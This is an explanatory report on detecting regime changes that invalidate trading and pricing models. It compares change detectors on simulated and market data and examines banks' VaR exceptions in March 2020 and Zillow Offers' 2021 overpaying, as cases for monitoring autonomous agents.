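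The simulated prices follow the Heston model, in which the variance of returns fluctuates around a long-run level, and the market has three regimes. In the first design, the regimes differ in that level, with annual volatility of roughly 14%, 28% and 41%. In the second, all three regimes have the same long-run distribution of variance, but the variance returns to its average at different speeds, with half-lives from about 10 to over 200 trading days. Each path has 5,000 daily observations. A regime lasts at least 50 days and then has a 0.2% chance of ending each day.

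The simple detector was a CUSUM on the logarithm of squared returns, and the others were a hidden Markov model and six machine-learning classifiers. The classifiers used either 11 or 40 conventional features, such as volatility and the largest fall, with no signature, a raw signature or a compressed (log) signature. A classifier raised an alarm when its smoothed probability for a new regime passed a threshold and remained the highest of any regime for a set number of days.

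Lyu and Lee set each detector's thresholds on separate validation paths, for target rates of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 false alarms per 1,000 observations, then ran the detector once on test paths. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 100 observations after a true change that no earlier alarm had matched. Any other alarm was false, so if the first alarm after a change came on day 101, the change counted as missed and the alarm as false. The tables show the percentage of changes detected, with the average delay in days in brackets. The last row gives the percentage that random alarms would detect at the same false-alarm rates.

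First design, regimes with different levels of volatility:

| Detector | 0.5 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 12.4 (60) | 22.8 (58) | 35.0 (57) | 58.5 (48) |
| Hidden Markov model | 4.9 (63) | 18.0 (65) | 46.5 (60) | 74.8 (46) |
| 11 features | 5.7 (56) | 18.2 (65) | 43.0 (59) | 75.9 (49) |
| 11 features, log-signature | 5.5 (55) | 18.2 (64) | 42.3 (59) | 76.5 (50) |
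| 11 features, raw signature | 5.2 (57) | 17.5 (63) | 44.5 (59) | 77.6 (49) |
| 40 features | 5.1 (63) | 17.3 (65) | 42.6 (62) | 76.3 (50) |
| 40 features, log-signature | 5.2 (64) | 18.3 (65) | 44.5 (61) | 77.0 (50) |
| 40 features, raw signature | 5.2 (59) | 17.5 (65) | 46.1 (60) | 76.7 (50) |
| Random alarms | 5–7 | 11–13 | 21–25 | 44–46 |

Second design, regimes with different speeds:

| Detector | 0.5 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 |
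|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.8 (49) | 8.8 (47) | 18.2 (45) | 39.8 (43) |
| Hidden Markov model | 5.9 (50) | 10.8 (49) | 20.5 (48) | 47.0 (46) |
| 11 features | 6.2 (52) | 12.2 (49) | 22.5 (48) | 44.8 (45) |
| 11 features, log-signature | 6.1 (49) | 11.1 (52) | 22.8 (49) | 45.3 (46) |
| 11 features, raw signature | 6.2 (51) | 12.4 (51) | 24.8 (49) | 48.0 (46) |
| 40 features | 6.4 (50) | 11.4 (45) | 21.5 (48) | 44.0 (45) |
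| 40 features, log-signature | 6.3 (51) | 11.7 (49) | 23.2 (47) | 43.7 (45) |
| 40 features, raw signature | 6.1 (51) | 12.0 (50) | 23.5 (52) | 47.2 (45) |
| Random alarms | 5–6 | 10–11 | 20–21 | 41–43 |

In the first design, the best detector depends on the allowed false-alarm rate. CUSUM is clearly best at one false alarm per 1,000 days or fewer, and at the lowest rate the learned detectors do no better than random alarms. At two or more per 1,000 days, the hidden Markov model and the classifiers do much better than CUSUM. A firm that wants an alarm to halt its agent would probably choose a low rate and therefore CUSUM. If the alarm only reduced the agent's order size, five false alarms per 1,000 days might be acceptable, and a classifier would catch more changes.

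Even the best detector misses more than three-quarters of the changes at one false alarm per 1,000 days, and its average delay of 58 days is much longer than the nine days calculated above. In this design, volatility drifts towards its new level after a regime change, with a half-life of about 40 to 50 trading days, instead of jumping there immediately. Some of the changes are also smaller than a doubling. The average delays exclude every change that a detector missed.

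In the second design, no detector works well. Random alarms that land in a 100-day window arrive about halfway through it on average, so chance alone would produce delays of around 50 days. CUSUM has nothing to detect because the average size of moves does not change.

Adding signatures did not produce earlier alarms. Of 32 comparisons of detection rates with and without them, five were significant individually, but none remained so after Lyu and Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. Signatures did help the classifiers recognise regimes already in force for some time. In the second design, they raised one classifier's accuracy from 39.8% to 44.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. But the signature classifiers whose results Lyu and Lee broke down by time since the last change showed no clear gain in the first 25 days, when a firm most needs the warning.

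The simulation probably overstates the classifiers' performance. Each trained on ten paths from the same model that generated the test paths. Those ten paths are equivalent to about 200 years of daily data with every regime correctly labelled, which no firm has.

### Heavy tails and bad data

Real returns have *heavy tails*: extreme days are far more common than a normal distribution predicts. This can greatly increase a detector's false-alarm rate. In the volatility example, a single day of 4.5 standard deviations is enough to take the CUSUM from zero past its threshold of 6.9. Such a day occurs about once in 150,000 days under a normal distribution, but about once in 230 days under a common heavy-tailed alternative (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same volatility). A detector designed for one false alarm in 1,000 days would therefore raise more than four times as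 many. Yu and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by simulation with data from before any change, which would reveal this problem if the sample contains enough extreme days.

Bad data, such as a misprinted price or a trade that an exchange later cancels, cause a similar problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, work out what any detector can achieve when a fraction ε of the observations may be arbitrary. If the firm assumes only that the good data have a standard deviation of at most σ, no detector with a controlled false-alarm probability can reliably find a shift in the mean smaller than

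σ · √(ε/2)

With ε at 2%, the limit is 0.1 standard deviations. In the worst case, errors on about five days a year could therefore hide the complete loss of a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, however long the firm waited. This limits what can be guaranteed and is not a forecast, because real errors are rarely arranged in the most damaging way.

For larger shifts, up to about the size of the normal noise, Tang and colleagues recover the usual rule that halving the shift quadruples the delay. Beyond that size, a larger shift shortens the delay only slightly, and eventually not at all, because the detector still has to rule out that the latest values are errors. Their detector compares the earliest data with the most recent, using medians for short windows and an outlier-resistant mean for longer ones. The firm must specify how much of the data may be bad and how heavy the tails are. The theory also assumes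 independent observations, but large market moves tend to cluster.

### Changes in correlation

The way two markets move together can change while each still looks normal on its own. If the correlation between daily stock and bond returns goes from −0.3 to +0.3 while both volatilities stay the same, the information per observation is 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²) with ρ = 0.3, or about 0.20. A CUSUM on the pair would then take about 35 days to detect the change at one false alarm per 1,000 days.

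*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines a subtler change, in how today's values depend on yesterday's. In one example, each of two series depends on its own previous value before the change and on the other's previous value after it. The variances and the same-day correlation stay the same, so even a joint test on same-day values does not detect the change. The paper's method continually re-estimates the matrix that links one day's values to the next day's, tracks its main eigenvalues, and raises an alarm when they keep moving in one direction.

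Khamesi and colleagues compared seven methods by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On simulated pairs of series with heavy tails, CHASM scored 0.73, the next-best method 0.62 and a Bayesian online detector 0.53. With normal noise, CHASM scored 0.75 and the runner-up 0.74. Each score is the method's best over a range of settings, so the methods did not share a false-alarm rate, and the ranking might change if they did. The real data came from motion sensors, images, text and video, and included no market prices. CHASM is also unsuited to detecting the stock–bond change, because it tracks links between one day and the next, and the hedge failed because same-day correlation changed. They suggest extending the method to such cases.

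### Do learned detectors win on real market data?

Measuring a detection delay requires knowing when the shift happened, and in real markets that date is often a matter of opinion. For example, suppose a detector monitoring stock–bond correlation fired on 16 March 2020. The alarm would be about 50 trading days late if the correlation changed at the new year, but only about 15 if it changed in the last week of February. An alarm in early December 2019 would count as false under either assumed date, though it might have been an early warning.

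When a model chooses the dates of regime changes, the result can depend on where the fitting starts. *Persistent structural regimes in Bitcoin transactions relate to market cycles* (2026) fitted one model to 760 weeks of Bitcoin transaction data from 20 different starting points. Eleven runs produced a history with eight episodes, and the other nine produced a different history with seven. The first history fitted the data better statistically, but the second matched the rises and falls of the price more closely. A detector's measured delay could therefore depend on which history it is tested against. *ASRI* (2026), an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, treats its regime labels as an aid to interpretation and not as evidence of sharply separate regimes. For order-book data, *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2026) notes that no exchange-verified labels of anomalies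 are available.

Some researchers judge a regime model by its profits instead. *Explainable Regime-Aware Investing* (Boukardagha, 2026) reports that a portfolio guided by a learned hidden Markov model earned a much better return for its risk than an equal-weight portfolio or the S&P 500. Neither benchmark uses a detector, so the result does not show that the learned model beats a simple one, such as a rule that sells when volatility passes a limit. A portfolio can also do well despite late alarms if its other rules are good.

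Lyu and Lee's second experiment is a fairer test because it forecasts an outcome that can be measured afterwards. They used daily returns from 2005 to 2025 to forecast whether the next month's volatility would be in the low, middle or high third of its past range. A simple regression on volatility over the last 1, 5 and 22 days was right 56.2% of the time in the US and 57.5% in other developed markets, averaged over the three classes. The best classifier reached 57.9% in the US, a difference well within the margin of error, and every classifier did worse than the regression in the other markets. Assuming that the next month would be like the last one gave 55.8% in the US and 56.8% in the other markets.

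Signatures were more useful as an addition to the regression, raising its accuracy in the US to 58.9%. Accuracy did not reliably improve outside the US, and the better US forecasts did not noticeably improve a portfolio that used them to adjust its exposure. These results do not support the claim that learned methods beat simple ones on real data, at least for volatility. The forecasts were monthly, though, so a learned detector could still be better at spotting the first days of a shift.

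A firm can partly avoid the dating problem by adding an artificial shift to real data. For example, it can pick a random date in a series of past returns and double every return after it. The firm then knows exactly when the shift happened, and the data keep their real extremes and clusters. But the test covers only the kinds of shift the firm has thought of.

A firm could also detect change without defining regimes. In *Regimes*, Mulliner, Harvey and colleagues (2026) look for the past dates when economic conditions were most similar to today's, and use what happened next to decide what to buy. They designed the method for investing, but a firm could turn it into an alarm that fires when no date in the agent's test period resembles the present. That would be a more direct check than a regime label on whether the agent has left its validated range.

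### A proposed detector of speculative regimes

A 2026 workshop paper, *Unsupervised Detection of Speculative Regimes and the Empirical Audit of Agentic Responsibility*, applies regime detection to the trading agents themselves. It is motivated by the risk that many agents built on language models will make the same decisions at the same time. It sorts market data into "responsible" and "speculative" states using a Gaussian mixture model, which divides data into bell-shaped clusters, and the Hurst exponent, which measures whether price moves tend to continue or reverse. In data from 2024 to 2026, the probability of entering the speculative state was 0.04 for Bitcoin and 0.01 for the S&P 500 fund SPY, though SPY tended to stay in it longer. The paper suggests using these transitions to trigger trading halts.

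The method can show that market behaviour in the period falls into groups with different roughness and tails. This is limited evidence, because a mixture model set to fit two clusters will produce two, and they will naturally differ in the features used to separate them. The method cannot show that language-model agents caused the speculative state, because traders cannot be identified from prices, and markets had turbulent periods with heavy tails long before such agents existed. A simple check would be to run the same method on data from before 2020. If the speculative state appears there too, it is not a sign of AI agents.

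A firm or regulator also cannot calculate a false-alarm rate for the proposed halts without independent evidence of when agents' trades were synchronized, but the entry probabilities suggest how often the halts would happen. If each step is one day, a halt at every entry would stop Bitcoin trading after about 25 responsible days on average and SPY trading after about 100. To keep false alarms to one per 1,000 days, at least nine in ten of the SPY halts would have to be justified.

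## March 2020: counting losses that banks' risk models did not predict

Large banks have run a simple change detector on their risk models since the late 1990s. Every day a model estimates how much the bank could lose the next day, and the bank counts the days when it loses more. In the first three months of 2020, nine of the largest US banks counted 57 such days between them, about ten times as many as accurate models would have produced. Supervisors then suspended most of the penalty the count would have triggered.

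These models measured risk but did not trade, and people read the results and decided what to do. An autonomous trading agent could still have the same kind of check, because the count needs only a forecast of losses and a record of actual losses.

### Value at risk and the three zones

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. At the 99% level, a bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than that on one day in 100, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Each such day is called an *exception*.

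Banks often calculate VaR by historical simulation. They apply each daily market move from the past year to today's positions and rank the resulting losses. With 250 days of history, the 99% VaR lies between the second- and third-worst losses, so it rises to crisis levels after about three extreme days. With the two years of history that HSBC (2020) uses, this takes about five.

The rules for counting exceptions come from the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision. Its *Application guidance* places a model in the green zone if it had up to four exceptions over the past 250 trading days, in the yellow zone if it had five to nine, and in the red zone if it had ten or more. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses, because the formula multiplies VaR by 3 for green, 3.4 to 3.85 for yellow and 4 for red.

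The Committee's probabilities show how often a model ends the year in each zone:

| True daily chance of an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone in about one year in nine, while a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays there in more than four years in ten. The Committee accepts that no single threshold avoids both errors, so it has a yellow zone, where the bank can argue that its model is sound.

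### How long the fifth exception takes

If returns are normal and VaR does not adjust, an 80% rise in volatility raises the daily chance of an exception from 1% to about 10%. The fifth exception then arrives after about 50 trading days on average, assuming no earlier ones are still in the count. If volatility doubles, the chance is 12% and the fifth exception takes about 41 days, compared with nine for the CUSUM detector in the last section. The count is slower because it ignores the size of each loss. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* reports that some US banks lost more than four times their VaR on some days in early 2020. Each of those days added one to the count, just as a loss of 1.01 times VaR would have.

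The count also does not reflect timing, so five exceptions in a month lead to the same multiplier as five spread over a year. The probabilities in the table are calculated on the assumption that an exception today does not make one tomorrow more likely. Under that assumption, an accurate model would have five exceptions within 20 trading days in only about one year in 11,000.

A firm could raise an alarm whenever two exceptions come within seven trading days of each other. An accurate model would set off this alarm about once in six years. After a shift to a 10% daily chance of an exception, the alarm would go off after 29 days on average instead of 50. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because real exceptions cluster. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Anderson and Mawhirter, 2023) found that exceptions in the past ten business days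 helped predict new ones, more strongly during the crisis than in 2019.

### Exceptions in early 2020

The S&P 500 fell 34% from its peak on 19 February 2020 to its low on 23 March, and US exchanges halted all share trading four times in March. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the main study of the banks' exceptions, uses confidential data that banks gave to the Federal Reserve. The nine systemically important banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each in the first quarter and lost a combined $6.3 billion on those days. Corporate credit contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions, interest rates to 32 and shares to 20.

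The first exceptions came in the week of 24 February, within seven trading days of the market's peak, and were mostly due to losses on shares. The study's data page, the Federal Reserve's *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021), shows that losses were largest in the week of 9 March. By then, credit and interest rates were the main cause. A risk modeller at a European bank described the same sequence in *FRTB*, a special report by the trade publication Risk.net (Wilkes, 2020). The bank's model had already incorporated the fall in shares when corporate credit plummeted and caused new exceptions. These occurred even though the bank had recently shortened the history behind its VaR to make it react faster.

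The Federal Reserve's figures pool the banks, so the date of a typical bank's fifth exception can only be estimated. If the average bank's exceptions were evenly spaced from 24 February to the end of March, the fifth came around 23 March, the day of the market's low. The fifth probably came some days earlier, because the losses were concentrated in the middle of March, but the S&P 500 was already 25% to 32% below its peak throughout the week before the low. With the same even spacing, an alarm triggered by two exceptions within seven days would have gone off around 5 March, when the index was about 11% below its peak.

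The official consequences were due even later, because exceptions are formally counted once a quarter. Supervisors could have acted sooner on the raw reports, some of which HSBC had to send within two business days of an exception.

The number of exceptions varied between banks. In the first quarter, Wells Fargo had eight, JP Morgan and Bank of America seven each, Citi four and BNY Mellon none. finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reports that the Swiss bank UBS had three. NatWest Markets, a British trading bank, had seven, all in March, according to NatWest Group's *Pillar 3 report H1 2020* (2020). It also had exceptions the previous autumn, so it would have reached five sooner.

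### Exceptions at banks that were making money

US supervisors count *hypothetical* losses, meaning what a bank would have lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day. Actual results also include trades made during the day. In March 2020, customers traded heavily, and Abboud and colleagues found that the largest banks' profits on new positions more than covered the losses on old ones. In the first half of the year, HSBC had eight exceptions on hypothetical results and three on actual results, while NatWest Markets had seven on hypothetical results and two on actual results.

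A loss limit like the one in the August 2007 example would have missed much of this shift because the banks were making money overall. Counting losses on positions held fixed measures the quality of the forecast separately from the skill or luck of whoever trades afterwards.

Actual losses did reveal one shift in the relationship between two prices. Gold futures normally hedge physical gold well because their prices move together, but an unprecedented gap opened between them when the pandemic disrupted refining and transport. The gap contributed to two of HSBC's three exceptions on actual results.

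### Was the model or the market at fault?

Abboud and colleagues tested several standard models on a simple portfolio of US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. Besides historical simulation they used GARCH, which updates the variance each day according to

σ²(t) = ω + α · r²(t−1) + β · σ²(t−1)

where r is the unexpected part of the return, α is the weight on yesterday's surprise, β is the weight on yesterday's variance and ω is a constant.

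| Model | Exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, data and parameters updated daily | 6 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 and data a week late | 11 |
| Average of the nine banks, on their own portfolios | 6.3 |

An accurate model would have had fewer than one unpredicted loss. Even the best GARCH model failed partly because the market's behaviour had changed. The model's α, the weight it gives to the latest squared return, was 0.29 when estimated on data up to 6 March and 0.39 three weeks later. If the market falls 5% in a day when volatility has been 1%, the first value gives a volatility forecast of about 2.8% for the next day and the second about 3.2%.

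The evidence only partly supports Abboud and colleagues' conclusion that unusual markets, more than poor models, caused the exceptions. They acknowledge that banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times, which reduces exceptions in a crisis, so an average close to the best benchmark may make the banks' models look better than they are. Stale data and parameters also raised the GARCH model's exceptions from six to 11, and banks can keep both up to date.

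Comparing market moves with the Federal Reserve's severe stress scenario, published that February, gives better evidence that the market had left the range banks had prepared for. The scenario included a fall of 0.60 percentage points in the 10-year Treasury yield, but the yield actually fell 1.34 points during the quarter. For corporate credit spreads, the scenario was harsher than what happened, so only some markets had clearly left that range.

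### How supervisors softened the penalty

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) acted first, on 30 March. It wanted to avoid excessively *procyclical* capital requirements, which rise when markets are already under stress (*Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020). A bank that goes from the green zone to the red needs a third more of this capital. Without spare capital, it has to cut its positions by a quarter, which would add to the selling much as the funds' forced sales did in August 2007.

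The PRA kept the multiplier rules but let banks offset capital increases caused by new exceptions by holding less capital for risks that VaR leaves out. In its example, a bank starts with four exceptions, 1,000 of capital based on VaR and 400 for the other risks. Three new exceptions raise the first amount to 1,217, and the bank may cut the second to 183, so the total stays at 1,400. Banks still had to monitor and analyse their exceptions.

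The European Central Bank (ECB) followed on 16 April with a temporary cut in a different multiplier, which supervisors set themselves to compensate for a bank's possible underestimation of risk (ECB, 2020). It wanted banks to keep buying and selling for customers. US regulators froze the exception multipliers at their end-2019 values, which reduced banks' market-risk capital requirement by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. They later excluded every exception that occurred from 6 to 27 March.

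That June, the EU passed *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020), which allowed supervisors to exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 case by case if flaws in the model had not caused them. The UK switched to that system in October under the PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020).

### Did the relief blunt a working signal?

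Andrea Enria, then the ECB's head of banking supervision, argued that a major spike in volatility is a system-wide problem rather than a problem with one bank's model. The Basel Committee had anticipated this in its guidance, which notes that a "major regime shift" can produce many exceptions for a single reason, and that these may not deserve the same response as separate failures. Capital charges were also rising without the penalty, because VaR itself had risen. At the Dutch bank ABN Amro, six exceptions raised the multiplier from 3 to 3.5, or 17%, but the whole charge rose by 57%, according to *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1* (2020).

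However, the exceptions correctly showed that the models were failing. Peter Quell, a risk modeller at Germany's DZ Bank, attributes them to VaR systems that could not adapt quickly enough to the rise in volatility. Slow adaptation is a property of the model, even if it takes a volatile market to expose it. A blanket exclusion also treats a bank with eight exceptions the same as one with none, and it gives banks less reason to build models that adapt faster if they expect supervisors to excuse them in the next crisis.

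The PRA let banks hold less capital against risks missing from VaR just when VaR had proved unreliable. The ECB's cut could help only banks that already had an add-on because its supervisors doubted their models. Wilkes reports that both methods had some perverse effects and left some banks only partly compensated.

The exceptions were good evidence that the models were unreliable that month but weak evidence that banks had built them badly. Waiving the capital penalty was therefore defensible, especially as the penalty might have forced banks to sell assets. But the Basel guidance also suggests requiring a bank to update its model for the new regime as quickly as possible, and the PRA asked only for continued monitoring and analysis. Requiring updates as well would have been a response to the models' failure that didn't force banks to sell.

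### The rules since 2020

The Basel Committee had already designed a replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. It bases capital on average losses beyond a percentile in a past period of stress, so requirements rise less when volatility rises. It still counts exceptions, with an amber zone instead of a yellow one. The new multiplier ranges from 1.5 to 2, so exceptions can still raise it by at most a third.

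A new test applies to each trading desk. Wilkes reports that a desk with 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or 30 at the 97.5% level, must switch from its own model to a standard formula, which usually requires more capital. This is like a fallback for an agent, where a simpler method takes over when the model fails. But it is slow, because at a 10% daily chance of an exception, the twelfth takes 120 trading days on average. Supervisors may also let a desk keep its model in exceptional conditions, so relief like that of 2020 is now part of the rules.

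The Committee's start date was January 2023, but many countries have delayed. In 2025 the EU postponed its version to January 2027, and the UK planned to introduce the part on banks' own models in 2028, so banks in both stayed on the older count through 2026. In the US, the older count still affected capital requirements in 2025. After the tariff shock that April, exceptions at US banks reached their highest level since 2021, in a quarter of record trading revenue, and JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more capital, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

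### Counting exceptions for a trading agent

A firm could apply the test to an agent over much shorter periods, using a risk model that forecasts the agent's 99% loss for every five minutes of the trading day. If the chance of an exception rose from 1% to 10%, an alarm set for the fifth exception would take about four hours to fire on average, and an alarm set for two exceptions within seven periods would take about two and a half. The second alarm would fire about once every 20 trading days with nothing wrong, even if exceptions did not cluster. Both alarms are far too slow for an agent that can reach its loss limit in two minutes, but either could show that an agent with a small daily loss is using an outdated estimate of risk.

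The firm should measure each loss on the positions the agent held at the start of the period, as supervisors do with banks. Otherwise, profits from trades made during the period could hide a failed forecast.

A bank also needs to decide before a crisis which consequences of an alarm its managers may waive. For example, it could let them postpone a decision to withdraw a trading agent's approval, but keep the agent's order size halved until someone has updated the risk model and tested it on the new data.

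## Zillow Offers in 2021: a pricing model that met an unfamiliar housing market

Zillow, a US property website, began buying and reselling homes in 2018. It had to wait three to six months to find out whether it had paid too much for a house, whereas a bank can compare its loss forecast with the actual result a day later. In the second half of 2021, Zillow bought about 18,000 homes, on which it expected to lose well over $500 million. It closed the home-buying business that November.

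### How Zillow set its offers

Zillow Offers was an *iBuyer*, a company that makes quick cash offers for homes, repairs them and resells them. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit over the business, outlines how Zillow priced a home. Zillow started from the Zestimate, its model's estimate of the home's current value, which a pricing expert then adjusted. Other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate as the initial offer for some homes, without an expert's adjustment.

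Zillow aimed to earn fees from many sales and make little on each home. According to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, it wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", and it aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the November 2021 earnings call that Zillow had tested this plan on historical data and in simulations (transcript in Zillow Group, 2021). In effect, the plan had been validated for a housing market that Zillow could forecast to within about 2% several months ahead.

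The obvious monitor for such a business is the forecast error on each home:

error = resale price / forecast resale price − 1

A company finds out that it overpaid for a home only when the home sells, and it keeps buying in the meantime. The timeline below assumes that a company buys about 745 homes a week, Zillow's pace in the third quarter of 2021, and pays an average of $400,000 each. It also assumes that from week 0 every offer is 5% too high, or $20,000 on average.

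| Weeks since the shift | What the company can see | Homes bought since the shift | Loss already committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unusual | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The first homes come out of renovation and go on sale | 3,700 | $75 million |
| 13 | The quicker homes have sold | 9,700 | $194 million |
| 26 | The slower homes have sold | 19,400 | $387 million |

If Zillow had kept buying homes at its first-quarter pace, it would have lost only $37 million after 13 weeks. The same errors cost five times as much because Zillow increased its purchases fivefold before discovering them.

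The first errors also tend to look smaller than they really are, because homes bought cheaply sell faster than overpriced ones. And even a model that is right on average across all homes will overpay on average for the ones it buys. Suppose its offers are 5% too high on half of all homes and 5% too low on the other half. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the purchases are overpriced, and the company overpays by 2.5% on average. That alone would exceed a 2% guardrail, and a back-test that scores the model on every home sold in a city would not reveal it.

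### From offers that were too low to offers that were too high

House prices rose in early 2021 faster than Zillow's models predicted. Its offers were too low, so owners rejected many of them, while the homes it did buy sold for more than forecast. On 4 May, its finance chief told investors that purchases were behind plan as the company was refining its models to catch up with prices.

Zillow then bought far more homes. The figures below come from its own reports, several as quoted in the shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). The return is the profit before interest on homes sold that quarter.

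| Quarter | Homes bought | Return on homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2020 | 1,789 | +6.7% |
| First, 2021 | 1,856 | +5.5% |
| Second, 2021 | 3,805 | +5.8% |
| Third, 2021 | 9,680 | Write-down of $304 million on unsold homes |
| Fourth, 2021 | 8,594 | −5% to −7% (forecast in November) |

Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter (Michigan Public, 2021), so its unsold stock grew by more than 6,600. On 18 October it confirmed that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year. It attributed this to a renovation backlog and limited capacity (National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021)). On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

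Zillow was still bound by the contracts it had signed before the pause. In its results that day, Zillow Group (2021) expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy when the third quarter ended. Nearly half of the total loss therefore came from purchases completed in the quarter when it stopped making offers. An agent that buys homes needs a fallback that allows for weeks of binding commitments, whereas a trading agent can cancel an open order in milliseconds.

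The returns in the table fell outside the guardrail for three quarters in a row before Zillow lost any money on its forecasts. If Zillow had treated the guardrail as an alarm for high returns as well as low ones, the alarm would have gone off by 10 February 2021, when the company reported the 6.7% return, eight months before the pause. It would have been a slightly noisy signal of forecast error, since Zillow attributed part of the profit to lower costs per home. The company did notice that its models were forecasting too little growth and responded, but it was correcting for errors on homes it had bought months earlier.

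Such a correction can overshoot. Suppose a model forecasts that prices will rise 4% while the company holds a home, but they rise 9%. The company discovers the 5-point error when it resells, and raises its offers by 5%. If price growth has meanwhile fallen back to 4%, the original forecast is right again and every new offer is 5% too high. The company won't see that in its resales for another three to six months, and until then it keeps reporting good profits on the earlier homes. Zillow's 5.8% return, published in August, likewise mostly described homes bought before the largest increases in its offers.

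### What the shareholders allege, what Zillow accepts and what the courts decided

**The shareholders' complaint** relies largely on press reports and accounts from unnamed former employees. The shareholders allege that Zillow's managers launched "Project Ketchup" in spring 2021 to catch up with Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, and raised offers above the price that the model and analysts had reached. One former employee estimated that the first general increase, around the end of May, averaged about 4 percentage points and that the total reached 7 to 8 points by July. Another, who priced homes, remembered a $75,000 addition to an $800,000 offer. He said that additions affected about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September.

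The same employees' accounts leave it unclear how far people were overruling a machine. The analyst believed his additions reflected where Zillow's machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days. When his colleagues complained that the additions were too high, the team insisted the system was working properly. His additions may therefore have come partly from a second model. The other employee said that the pricing team set the increases and that nobody changed the algorithm itself.

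In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, Zillow Group says it adjusted its prices to avoid offering sellers too little while home prices were soaring. It says the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark" when price growth slowed sharply in summer 2021, and it denies fraud. Both sides agree that Zillow adjusted its offers upwards and that the adjusted offers turned out too high. They disagree about whether managers were trying to make the prices accurate or to buy more homes, and whether Zillow misled investors by crediting better models for the surge in purchases.

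The courts have not decided which account is right. In December 2022 the district court let most of the claims proceed, but at that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true. The court allowed the shareholders to sue as a group in August 2024, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (KSL, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). On 28 October, without admitting wrongdoing, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million, of which insurers would cover about $48 million (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). A judge still has to approve the settlement. If that happens, the trial planned for September 2027 will not take place, and the former employees' statements will not be tested in court.

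Zillow's expected losses give some support to the alleged size of the increases. The company expected to lose 5% to 7% on homes sold in the fourth quarter. If it had paid 7 to 8 points less for the same homes, it would have roughly broken even or made up to 3%. But many owners would have refused the lower offers, and the averages come from one employee's memory.

### Which signals came before the losses

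Zillow could learn something about its prices before it resold the homes. According to the complaint, a dashboard updated daily showed how many offers it made, how many owners accepted and how many homes it bought. The company also tracked how much a home's value changed between the offer and the completed purchase. The table gives estimates of how soon each signal could have revealed the overpaying that summer.

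| Signal | Earliest warning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the offer and the model's price | Immediately | The model is too low in a rising market |
| Share of offers that owners accept | Days | Offers have become more accurate |
| Price change from offer to purchase | Weeks | A normal seasonal slowdown |
| Growth in unsold stock | Weeks | A shortage of builders |
| Reviews of homes still unsold after 60 or 90 days | Two to three months | Slow renovation |
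| Forecast error at resale | Three to six months | Unexpected repair problems |

Zillow could have measured **the gap between offers and model prices** without any outcome data. A rule requiring approval for any offer more than 2% above the model's price would have applied from the first general increase. It would also have applied in a month when the increase was justified, since the model's prices had been too low that spring. The gap shows that the company is relying on something it has not tested, and only later data can show whether the new price is wrong.

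Acceptance rates are the quickest evidence of how a price compares with the market. If twice as many owners suddenly accept, the offers have probably gone from too low to about right, or from about right to too high, and the rate alone can't show which. Zillow's dashboard compared purchases with a target, so a jump in acceptances counted as progress. The same jump could have served as a warning if Zillow had set an upper limit on the acceptance rate as well as a lower one.

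**The price change from offer to purchase** was probably the best early signal. It had already helped Zillow discover in the spring that it was underestimating price growth. Because it covers only weeks, it would have shown the summer slowdown well before the resales did. A firm could run a formal detector such as CUSUM on it.

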